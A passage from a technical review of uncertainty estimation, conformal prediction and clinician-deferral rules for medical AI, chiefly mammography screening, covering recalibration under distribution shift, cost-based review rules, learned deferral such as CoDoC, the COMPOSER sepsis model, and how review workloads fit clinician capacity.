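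Thresholds can also become unsuitable over time. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set thresholds for Google's mammography software on images from around 2016 and ran it silently at two British screening services in 2023 and 2024. The software would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, but the old thresholds no longer suited its scores. One likely cause was a newer scanner, which in the older data had a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor.

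Studies that measure coverage directly have found larger failures. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, prediction sets with a 90% target had 90.5% coverage on photographs from the original source and 65.7% on photographs from elsewhere. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for a kidney disease model fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% in a different population. One version of the model gave a single answer for almost everyone there, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong, so a clinician who took a single answer as a sign of certainty would have had no warning of the errors.

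With a single threshold, a change in prevalence alone can make coverage miss its target. Suppose coverage is 60% among the sick and 91% among the healthy. Overall coverage is then 90.7% at a prevalence of 1%, but 84.8% at 20%. Mehrtens and colleagues confirmed this effect by changing the mix of tumour and normal tissue in a test set without changing the images. Class thresholds avoid this problem, because coverage within each class stays the same however common the class is, provided that the disease still looks the same.

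### What weighting and online updating assume

If a clinic knows how its new patients differ from the calibration patients, it can correct for the difference by weighting. Suppose women over 60 make up 20% of the calibration set but 40% of new patients. When the clinic calculates the threshold, it gives each older woman in the calibration set a weight of 2 and each younger woman a weight of 0.75. This correction is valid if only the mix of patients has changed (covariate shift), so that women with the same characteristics and images have the same risk as before.

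A second kind of weighting suits a change in prevalence. If cancers make up 10% of the calibration set but 0.8% of the screened women, each cancer in the calibration set counts as 0.08 of a person. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) sets out the assumption behind this weighting, which is that the prevalence has changed but images of sick patients look the same as before, as do images of healthy ones. A new scanner violates both this assumption and the one behind the first kind of weighting, because it changes what a given cancer looks like and therefore how likely cancer is for a given image.

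When the assumptions fail, the weighted results can be poor. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic tumours, reports coverage of about 85% at best against a target of 95%, even after weighting for the change in patients. When Li and colleagues applied a label-shift method to their radiomics model, it released 84.5% of the patients who died. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if nothing is known about the kind of change, no amount of unlabelled data from the new site can identify the right class thresholds, so the site needs patients with known diagnoses.

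Online methods make no assumption about how patients change. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the working error rate after every outcome:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.1%, which makes later sets larger. A correct set raises it to 10.1%. The rate settles only when there is one miss for every nine correct sets.

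In screening, the outcomes arrive late. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this rule when each outcome becomes known only τ patients later. If the working rate starts at 10%, they prove that after T patients the average error rate differs from the target by at most

τ × (0.9/γ + 1) / T.

With a step size γ of 0.01 and immediate outcomes (τ = 1), average coverage is certain to be within 5 percentage points of the target after 1,820 patients. When outcomes are delayed, reaching that guarantee takes 1,820 times the length of the delay. If outcomes take 39 months, as in the British study, that is about 5,900 years. This is a worst case, and larger steps shorten it, but it leaves a screening programme with no useful guarantee. Delay also makes the adjustments less steady. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*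 (2026) points out that the method can overshoot because it issues many predictions before the effect of a change can be seen.

Even without a delay, the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so coverage could be poor at any given moment. It is also marginal, meaning that it averages over women with and without cancer. At 0.8% prevalence, a tool that missed every cancer would seem to be making too few errors, and the rule would respond by making the sets smaller. Updating separately on cancers avoids this, but provides only eight outcomes per 1,000 women. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a COVID-19 case study in which online updating restored marginal coverage, but the larger sets were much less informative.

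### When to recalibrate if outcomes take years

Recalibrating on labelled local cases works well when labels are easy to get. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from three clinics and found that its coverage fell short at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from those two clinics restored the coverage. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports 90.2% coverage at a 90% target after recalibration on the same number of images from an outside source. In both studies, an expert can label an image by looking at it.

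In mammography screening, a biopsy confirms a detected cancer within weeks, but a cancer that the readers missed may take years to appear. A programme that recalibrates early therefore has data mostly on cancers that are easy to see. The software that Kelly and colleagues tested found 91.3% of the cancers detected at the same screening round, but only 54.1% when cancers that appeared during the next 39 months were included. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible, or may not have existed, at the time of screening. A class threshold calculated only from cancers detected at screening would be too low for the full set, and the tool would release too many women with cancers that are hard to see.

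If a programme waits for complete outcomes, its calibration cases are at least three years old and may come from scanners it has since replaced. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate instead of waiting for outcomes. After about two weeks, they raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The software's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and to 10% at the other, where it was still too high to meet that aim. They also saw large swings from week to week, which make a real change hard to distinguish from chance.

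A programme that uses prediction sets can likewise monitor the shares of patients released, flagged and deferred, separately for each scanner. A sudden change is a good reason to recalibrate, but steady shares give little reassurance, because the kidney disease model kept giving single answers while most of them were wrong. Checking a sample of released cases gives more direct evidence.

A site should therefore calibrate on its own patients before first use, and again whenever it changes its scanners, its image-processing software or the population it invites. It should recalibrate once the delayed outcomes arrive. Checking subgroups takes far more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their services' detection rate of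 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would be 19,000 to 25,000. Until there are enough cancers from a new scanner to set its own threshold, the cautious choice is to keep "cancer" in every prediction set from that scanner, so that a clinician reads every case.

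## Rules that send a case to a clinician

A screening programme whose clinicians cannot read every case needs a rule that picks out the cases where a reading is worth its cost.

### What a review can change

The choice between recalling a woman and releasing her depends on her mean risk, so uncertainty alone does not justify a review. A wide interval matters only if new information could change that choice.

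Suppose a programme recalls women at a risk of 10% or more, which makes sense if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless recall. One woman's risk is known to be 5%. Another woman's risk has an 80% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 21%, which also averages 5%. Releasing either woman has an expected harm of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45 needless recalls.

Suppose an extra test could determine each woman's risk exactly. The programme would recall the woman with the uncertain estimate if her risk turned out to be 21% and release her if it was 1%. Her expected loss would fall to (0.2 × 0.79) + (0.8 × 0.01 × 9), or 0.23. For the woman with the firm estimate, the test would only confirm the 5%. A clinician who reads the mammogram may also see the tumour itself, so a reading can help both women.

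Whether an interval is too wide also depends on the patient. Riley and colleagues describe a man whose risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he might reasonably decline a biopsy. A healthy man of 40 with the same interval might worry about the 10% upper limit and ask for more tests.

### Weighing a miss against a review

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. The rule compares the expected cost of each option. In this example, a missed cancer costs as much as 1,000 reviews, and recalling a healthy woman costs as much as 20. If the reviewer is always right, the costs for a woman with risk p are:

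| Action | Expected cost, in reviews |
|---|---|
| Release | 1,000 × p |
| Recall automatically | 20 × (1 − p) |
| Review | 1 |

Release has the lowest expected loss when p is at most 0.1%, and automatic recall has the lowest when p is at least 95%. A clinician should read the cases in between. Without clinicians, the programme would have a single decision threshold of 20/1,020, or about 2%. The review band extends much further above that threshold than below it.

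At a prevalence of 0.8%, the average woman falls inside the band, and the tool may release only women whose risk is at most an eighth of the average, or 0.1%. In the earlier projection from the Johns Hopkins data, the released group contained six cancers among 6,394 women, just under 0.1%. But the rule applies to each woman, not to the group's average. Women just below the cut-off probably have a risk above 0.1%, so the rule would lower the cut-off and send more women to a clinician.

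The weights given to misses and false alarms are value judgements. Doctors who use ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian mass is cancer, set risk thresholds from 10% to 40%. A 10% threshold implies that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as bad. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* cites a suggestion that 6% may be more reasonable, because late treatment of an aggressive cancer does so much harm. That threshold implies that a miss is about 16 times as bad.

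Real reviewers make mistakes. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, report on the first human reader at two English screening centres. This reader caught 62.7% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months and cleared 92.8% of the women without cancer. With those error rates, the cost of a review rises to

1 + 1,000 × p × 0.373 + 20 × (1 − p) × 0.072.

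Release then has the lowest expected loss up to a risk of 0.39%, and automatic recall has the lowest at 4.5% and above. The recall threshold falls so far because a reader who misses over a third of cancers will wrongly clear some women whom the software would have recalled.

The 4.5% figure is probably much too low. The calculation assumes that the reader misses the same share of cancers at every level of estimated risk, but a cancer that looks obvious to the software is usually easier for a person to see too. Some of the cancers found later were probably also invisible at screening. A better rule would use the clinicians' accuracy at each score.

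### Common triggers

Most tools do not calculate costs and instead send a case to a clinician when some warning sign appears.

The simplest rule sends a case to a clinician when the estimated risk is near the decision threshold. *Interval of Uncertainty* (Landsheer, 2016) proposes a band of scores around the point where the score distributions of patients with and without the disease cross. Inside this band, right and wrong diagnoses are about equally common. A score at the crossing point is equally frequent in both groups, so a patient with that score has a risk equal to the prevalence. In breast screening that is 0.8%, well below the 2% threshold that the costs above imply. Any band of this kind also ignores how uncertain each patient's estimate is. For example, a band from 7% to 13% would exclude a woman with an estimated risk of 5%, even if her risk could be as high as 30%.

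A rule that sends every patient whose interval crosses the threshold to a clinician would catch such a woman. *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients* (Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues, 2023), the chemotherapy study mentioned earlier, tested this rule on the records of 8,439 patients. The threshold was 16%, roughly the share who needed emergency or hospital care within 30 days (the 20% given earlier comes from Riley and colleagues' summary). With 95% intervals, 46% of patients had predictions too uncertain to classify automatically, compared with 28% when the intervals covered one standard deviation either side of the mean.

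The cost rule doesn't favour either of these widths, yet the choice between them changes the number of reviews by more than half. With Fanconi and colleagues' best model, the share of patients needing review ranged from 7% to 72% across the thresholds and widths they tried. The method of calculating the intervals also mattered. A variational approximation gave wider spreads than sampling in almost every case, although this kind of approximation usually makes them too narrow.

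A third option, described earlier, is to review every patient whose prediction set does not contain exactly one label. This rule also selects a band of risks, but its limits come from calibration data instead of costs. Unlike the simpler bands, it can limit the number of missed cancers if each class has its own threshold. It can fail badly with a single threshold, as in the lung cancer audit.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With two answers, it is highest at a risk of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. This suits a programme whose decision threshold is near 50%, but screening thresholds are much lower. If the threshold is 2%, a woman with a 3% risk is close to it, yet her entropy is only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. A woman with a 20% risk is well above the threshold, but her entropy is 0.72. Disagreement within an ensemble has no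 built-in bias towards 50%, but it depends on the networks making different mistakes.

Software can also check the input for blurred or badly positioned images, and for images or records unlike those in the training data. This catches cases where the model's answer is unreliable, even when its confidence score is high. Prediction sets are a poor substitute, because they did not reliably grow for unfamiliar images in the cervical smear study. However, input checks send some harmless but unusual cases to clinicians, and they miss errors on images that look ordinary.

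### Why confident errors escape

Suppose a network gives a woman with cancer a risk of 0.05%, and every refit gives a similar risk. Her risk is far from the threshold, her interval is narrow, her prediction set contains only "no", and both entropy and disagreement are close to zero. These measures all come from the model's own output, so they cannot reveal its confident mistakes.

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (Pakravan, 2026) describes a network that identified cocaine addiction with 80% accuracy in a small dataset of brain scans from 138 people. Even with dropout sampling, a method meant to estimate a network's uncertainty, some of the wrong answers had a confidence of up to 95%.

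An input check would find such an error only if the scan looked unusual. The melanoma with a clinician's measuring marker, described earlier, might pass that check because markers were common in the training images. Clinicians could also read a random sample of released cases, but this is slow when the disease is rare. If six of every 10,000 women screened were released with cancer, a 2% sample would include one of them for about every 83,000 women screened, and the reader would still have to spot the cancer.

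### Comparing triggers at the same workload

Any trigger reduces errors if it sends enough cases to a clinician, so a fair comparison holds the workload constant. Researchers rank cases from most to least certain and let the tool decide only the most certain ones. They then plot a risk–coverage curve, which shows the tool's error rate on those cases against the share of cases it decides alone. This share is called coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. The curve is flat if a trigger picks cases at random. With a good trigger, the error rate falls quickly as the tool decides fewer cases.

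*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study that applied an entropy trigger to four conditions on chest X-rays. When the tool left 30% of its predictions to radiologists, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the rest rose by 7 to 9 percentage points, and balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. Those figures imply a remaining error of very roughly a fifth, which is too high for a tool that clears patients unaided.

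*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested a prediction-set trigger outside medicine, using a tool that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. Before tuning, 14.1% of the tool's automatic decisions were wrong. These errors made up 3.8% of all cases, which implies that the tool decided about 27% of cases automatically. If it had decided every case, it would have been wrong on about 13.6% of them, so the trigger did no better than choosing at random which cases to automate. After tuning, with separate limits for each outcome, only 3.2% of automatic decisions were wrong, but the tool decided only about 16% of cases.

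| Study | Trigger | Share sent to a person | Error rate on all cases | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koole and colleagues, skin images | Ensemble uncertainty | 20% | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| MacRae and colleagues, swallowing problems | Ensemble or dropout | 50% | About 20% | Under 10% |
| Saka, court cases | Prediction set, tuned | About 84% | About 13.6% | 3.2% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the triggers, because the studies used different cases and models. Koole and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, finding that a plain network's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost as well as an ensemble did. Developers should therefore check that a trigger that needs extra computation beats the model's own probability before adopting it.

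The usual curve is also a poor guide for screening because it counts every error equally. In the Johns Hopkins projection, sending only the elevated scores to clinicians would give a review rate of 3%, and about 0.4% of the released women would have cancer. Sending the intermediate scores as well would raise the review rate to 36% and lower the share with cancer to 0.09%. Both error rates are small, but the release miss rate is 50% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. Screening programmes should plot the release miss rate against the review rate.

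### Learning when the clinician is more likely to be right

Learned deferral accounts for the clinician's errors as well as the software's. Dvijotham and colleagues' system, CoDoC, was an early medical example. It works with a diagnostic model that cannot be changed, and it needs the model's score, the true diagnosis and the clinician's decision for each of a set of past cases.

CoDoC estimates how the software's scores are distributed in four groups: women with cancer whom the reader recalled, women with cancer whom the reader cleared, and the same two groups among healthy women. At a score where the software would clear a woman, deferring to the reader finds the cancers that the reader would catch but adds the reader's false alarms. At a score where the software would recall her, deferring avoids recalling the healthy women whom the reader would clear but loses the cancers that the reader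 would miss. The user chooses how to weigh sensitivity against specificity, and CoDoC defers at the scores where the gain is larger than the loss under that weighting. The calculation does not account for the resources that the review uses.

The set used to fit the British version had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few, many different cut-offs work equally well on past data and some of them fail on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions before comparing them. Dvijotham and colleagues then tested it on 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months:

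| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Deferring cases to two readers matched ordinary double reading in cancer detection, raised fewer false alarms and saved 1.4 readings per woman. The researchers and Google DeepMind (2023) both report 25% fewer false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 21%. Google DeepMind describes the setting as hypothetical.

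Dvijotham and colleagues also write that deferring to one reader was more accurate than double reading, with 15% of a single reader's workload. It raised fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. They had counted any shortfall of less than five points as equivalent.

Results elsewhere were mixed. At a New York hospital, CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But the test included only about 30 cancers, and a cancer counted only if a biopsy found it within 120 days. A radiologist's suspicion usually leads to the biopsy, so this makes the radiologists look more accurate than they are. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial products. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the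 score could have helped significantly. Deferral improves accuracy only when the clinician is better than the software at some scores and worse at others.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better than a model at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at diagnosing early liver scarring. A rule for choosing between them reduced the need for radiologists by 74% to 92%.

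A programme with several clinicians also has to choose who reads a deferred case. Earlier methods train a model on cases that every clinician has labelled, and the model may need retraining whenever the team changes. The method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids this by using prediction sets. If the set contains one diagnosis, the tool's answer is accepted. If it contains melanoma and a harmless mole, for example, the case goes to the clinician with the best record of telling those two apart, even if another clinician is more accurate overall.

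On skin images, this method needed 840 labels per expert instead of 8,000, and with two of the three networks tested it was more accurate than every trained alternative. However, the nine experts were simulated, and their accuracies ranged from 14% to 80%, a much wider spread than a real dermatology team is likely to have. The records used to compare them held 140 labels each, an average of 20 for each of the seven conditions. Bary and colleagues note that such small records often produce ties.

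### Setting a limit on the release miss rate

Angelopoulos and a group of imaging researchers proposed conformal triage in 2024. It sorts patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups without building prediction sets, using labelled cases from the hospital where the tool will run. One cut-off ensures that enough of the low-risk group are healthy, and another that enough of the high-risk group have the disease.

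A guarantee that 99% of the women released as low-risk are healthy is weak for a disease as rare as breast cancer, because a tool that released every woman would meet it. Screening needs a limit on the share of women with cancer whom the tool releases.

Conformal risk control can provide one. The programme collects n women with cancer and raises the release cut-off for as long as

(released cancers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

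The added 1 allows for the possibility that the tool will release the next woman with cancer. With a limit of 5%, the cut-off can release none of the cancers in a calibration set that has 19, and at most four in one that has 99. Because releasing a cancer is a yes-or-no error, this rule gives the same result as a separate conformal threshold for the cancer class, so the limit again holds only on average over calibration sets.

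A programme that calibrates once will want more certainty. If the true release miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses among n cancers would be 0.95 to the power n. This drops below 5% at n = 59. A programme that finds no misses among 59 cancers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%. At a prevalence of 0.8%, it would have to screen about 7,400 women to find that many. Allowing some misses takes more cancers:

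| Released cancers allowed | Calibration cancers needed | Women screened, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 7,400 |
| 1 | 93 | 11,600 |
| 2 | 124 | 15,500 |

A larger sample helps because, if the rule allows no misses, the cancer the tool rates least suspicious sets the cut-off, and the tool may release very few women from clinician review.

Fifty-nine cancers are still enough if the programme uses the same cancers to choose the cut-off, provided it starts from the strictest value and loosens it step by step. They are not enough if it tries ten unrelated rules and keeps the best, since one might pass by luck. Learn-then-Test, a framework that Saka names alongside conformal risk control, treats each rule as a hypothesis and corrects for the number tested. With the simplest correction, each of ten rules would have to pass at a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, which requires 104 cancers,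 or about 13,000 women. These limits all assume that new patients resemble the calibration patients.

### A sepsis model that answers "indeterminate"

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. To recognise unfamiliar patients and records with too much missing data, it condenses each record into a short numerical summary and compares this with stored summaries from patients with and without sepsis. If the new summary is too different from the stored ones, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate".

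The researchers trained and tested the sepsis model on 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments. It labelled as indeterminate about 20% of the prediction windows from patients without sepsis and about 8% of those from patients with it. In the intensive care unit of a hospital that had supplied no training data, the model raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by an ordinary neural network.

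However, the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both models caught the same share of sepsis cases, an 85% drop in false alarms should have raised that figure to about 67%. The two measures presumably count alarms differently, so it is hard to know how much difference a nurse would notice.

COMPOSER calculates risk only for familiar records, so an indeterminate case should raise no alert. In a screening programme that uses the triage rules above, the same finding would send the patient to a clinician. A missing alert is less dangerous in a hospital, where staff are watching the patient anyway and the model runs again an hour later, than in screening, where a woman without an alert would go home until the next round. COMPOSER labelled every window indeterminate for a median of 1.1% of sepsis patients. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious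 how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones, and suggest recommending extra laboratory tests for some of them.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on the use of COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. The model sent nurses 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and in over half of cases the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately. In the five months after its introduction, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% (interval 9.8% to 13.0%) that a statistical model had predicted from earlier trends.

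The study compared outcomes before and after the change, without randomisation. The actual death rate before the change was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The fall in the death rate was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study tested the alert as a whole, so it cannot show whether the indeterminate label contributed.

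*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER that adds a second check for borderline risk scores, those between 0.5 and 0.75. A language model read these patients' clinical notes and listed signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculation ranked the possible diagnoses. COMPOSER then raised an alert only if sepsis was among the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. It always raised an alert for scores above 0.75.

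In 1,746 past emergency visits, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity hardly changed (72.9% to 72.1%). A live test on 754 visits gave similar results. When the language model had to identify sepsis from the notes alone, its sensitivity was much lower, at 34.4%. Two clinicians examined 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had shown signs of a possible bacterial infection when the alert appeared.

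## Keeping the number of reviews within capacity

Before using a rule on patients, a programme can estimate how many cases the rule will send to clinicians. Flagged and deferred cases both need a clinician, so the review rate depends on the release cut-off alone. The higher cut-off determines only which reviews are urgent.

### What determines the review rate

If π is the prevalence, m the release miss rate and s the share of healthy people whom the tool releases, then

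review rate = 1 − π × m − (1 − π) × s.

At a prevalence of 0.8%, almost all the women are healthy, so the review rate is close to the share of healthy women whom the tool cannot release. That share depends on the limit on missed cancers and on the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random woman with cancer above a random healthy one. The table assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and that the calibration set is very large.

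| AUC | Review rate, 10% of cancers released | 5% released | 1% released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.80 | 54% | 68% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 25% | 50% |

The Johns Hopkins projection of a 36% review rate and a 7.5% release miss rate is about what one would expect from the 0.90 row.

A small calibration set makes the review rate hard to predict. With 19 calibration cancers, a 5% limit and an AUC of 0.90, four calibration sets in five would give a review rate between 28% and 77%. With 199 cancers, the range would be 37% to 52%. In the lung cancer audit by Li and colleagues, class thresholds sent 99.7% of patients to review when the calibration set had 20 patients and 85% when it had 51, the same rate as with the 61 patients mentioned earlier.

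A model that cannot rank patients sends nearly everyone to review. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (Adetunji, 2026) used electrical recordings of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Earlier studies of such recordings had reported AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Some researchers had cut each recording into segments and put segments from the same woman in both the training and test data, which can inflate accuracy. When Adetunji kept each woman's recording together, the AUC was 0.493, no better than chance.

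Coverage was still 89.7%, against a target of 90%, because 72.7% of the prediction sets contained both outcomes and so were always correct. The other 27.3% contained only one outcome, which was correct 62.4% of the time. Predicting a full-term birth for every woman would have been correct 87.3% of the time.

Adetunji does not report how many of the single answers were "term", but the other figures allow an estimate. If the sets were unrelated to the outcome, as the AUC suggests, about 18% of women got "term" alone and 9% got "preterm" alone. Clinicians would then review about 82% of women, including those flagged "preterm", and the tool would release about 18% of the women who went on to deliver early. A clinic that had planned its staffing around an AUC of 0.95 would have expected far fewer reviews.

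*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) measured the same trade-off on 15 datasets from medicine, finance and industry. A single threshold deferred 12.5% of cases, but the prediction sets included the true label for only 30.5% of rare-class cases. A separate threshold for each class raised that coverage to 92.2% and deferrals to 38.3%. A version that took costs into account covered 97.7% and deferred 71.9%.

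In the paper's summary, this last version has by far the lowest average cost, 0.021 per case, where a false alarm costs 1. With 71.9% of cases under review, the average can be that low only if a review costs almost nothing. When a review costs 0.5, the reported average is 0.313. The same results show that recalibrating random forests with isotonic regression raised deferrals from 26% to 41%, although the text says it lowered them. Deferrals probably rose because isotonic regression gives many patients identical risks, and ties enlarge the sets.

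### Minutes of work

Clinicians' time limits how many cases they can review, and a review rate does not measure time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports reading times from Norway's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Across 438,484 readings, the mean was 41 seconds and the median 25, excluding readings longer than ten minutes, which were probably interrupted. Two or three radiologists then discuss each suspicious case, which takes a little over two minutes, and a woman who is called back needs about an hour of one radiologist's time.

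To be cautious, Hovda and colleagues allowed a full minute per reading. On that basis, the programme's 247,000 examinations in 2024 took 6.5 person-years of reading, 2.9 of discussion and 6.2 of follow-up examinations. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save about 3.3 person-years, but a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6. The software saves one minute per woman and each recall takes 60 minutes, so the saving disappears once the recall rate rises by 1.7 percentage points.

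Cases that a tool sends to clinicians also take longer to read than the ones it would release. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied software in the German mammography screening programme that tags some mammograms as normal and warns radiologists who clear a very suspicious one (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 for untagged ones and 99 for those that set off a warning. The mean was 39 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 67 for all others.

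The software tagged 59% of the examinations as normal, but these took only about 46% of the reading time, so releasing them would cut reading time by less than 59%. Part of the difference may arise because radiologists read faster after seeing the tag. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, a study of everyday chest X-ray reading, found that reading times rose with the software's abnormality score. Displaying the software's results shortened readings of normal images but made no significant difference for abnormal ones.

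### What happens near full capacity

Suppose that one clinician can review 100 cases a day, that cases arrive at random, and that review times vary randomly around their average. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review, in days, is

1 / (reviews possible per day − arrivals per day).

With 80 arrivals a day, this time is 0.05 days, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 95 arrivals, 19% more, it is four times as long, at 0.20 days or 96 minutes. With 99 arrivals it is a full day, and with 100 or more the queue grows without limit. For a team, Singh and colleagues state that the queue is stable when the number of arriving patients times the review rate is smaller than the number of clinicians times the number of cases each can review.

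These delays matter most in urgent triage, such as reading brain scans for stroke. Software that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue does not add reading capacity. In *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), the radiologist interrupts other work for a flagged scan, so flagged patients wait only behind other flagged patients. If 10 of the 95 daily cases are flagged, their average wait falls from 96 minutes to about 5, while the average for unflagged patients rises to 107. Some of these unflagged patients may be urgent cases that the software missed or was never designed to detect.

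Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, extended this model to departments that use several such devices. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which has cleared more than 87 AI triage devices. In their simulations of brain imaging, the devices greatly shortened waits for the conditions they target but could substantially delay other urgent diagnoses. Ranking flagged scans by urgency usually shortened waits for the most urgent condition more than treating all flags alike did, but it lengthened waits for less urgent conditions.

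Screening mammograms are usually read in batches, and a delay of a day or two makes little difference to a woman whose next screen is two years away. A screening centre can therefore run close to full capacity, but it cannot exceed that capacity for long. A centre that receives 105 cases a day and reads 100 will have a backlog of 100 cases after 20 working days.

### Ways to stay within a limit

The simplest method is a fixed quota. The tool ranks the cases, clinicians read from the top until the quota is full, and the tool releases the rest. In screening, the ranking should follow estimated risk or expected cost, not entropy. Under the same assumptions as the first table, with an AUC of 0.90 and 80 cancers among 10,000 women, a quota has these effects:

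| Share of women reviewed | Release miss rate | Cancers released |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 25 |
| 20% | 17% | 14 |
| 30% | 10% | 8 |
| 44% | 5% | 4 |

With this model, a programme that can review only 20% of women cannot keep a promise to release at most 5% of cancers. Singh and colleagues propose raising the error rate until the reviews fit the programme's capacity. They correctly note that coverage then holds at the new target, but here that target would allow more than three times as many missed cancers. If the software adjusts the error rate automatically, it makes this change without anyone's agreement.

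Raising the allowed error rate also reduces deferrals only up to a point. In experiments by Bary and colleagues, deferrals fell at first as the error rate rose. With the simplest conformal score, they later increased because prediction sets became empty, and the method defers empty sets too.

Another drawback of a daily quota is that whether a woman is reviewed depends on who else came that day. A fixed cut-off chosen to match capacity avoids this and can be set from recent scores without diagnoses, but the number of reviews then varies from day to day. If 200 women come each day and the cut-off sends 20% to review, the average is 40 reviews, but about one day in 20 will have fewer than 29 or more than 51. The programme needs spare time or a short backlog to absorb this variation.

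The cut-off for deferring a case can also depend on the length of the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the lowest-cost policy defers a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of a review, including the delay it causes for later cases. If no more cases arrive, adding one to a queue of b cases adds (b + 1) times as much waiting as adding one to an empty queue. The longer the queue, therefore, the less reliable the model must be on a case for the policy to defer it. When the queue is full, the policy accepts every answer from the model.

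Saketos and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics and medical exam questions answered by language models. It helped when questions arrived faster than experts could handle them and made no difference when experts kept up. In screening, the same policy would mean that a clinician reads a mammogram on a quiet day but an identical one is released without review on a busy day. That is hard to justify when the backlog could wait until the following week.

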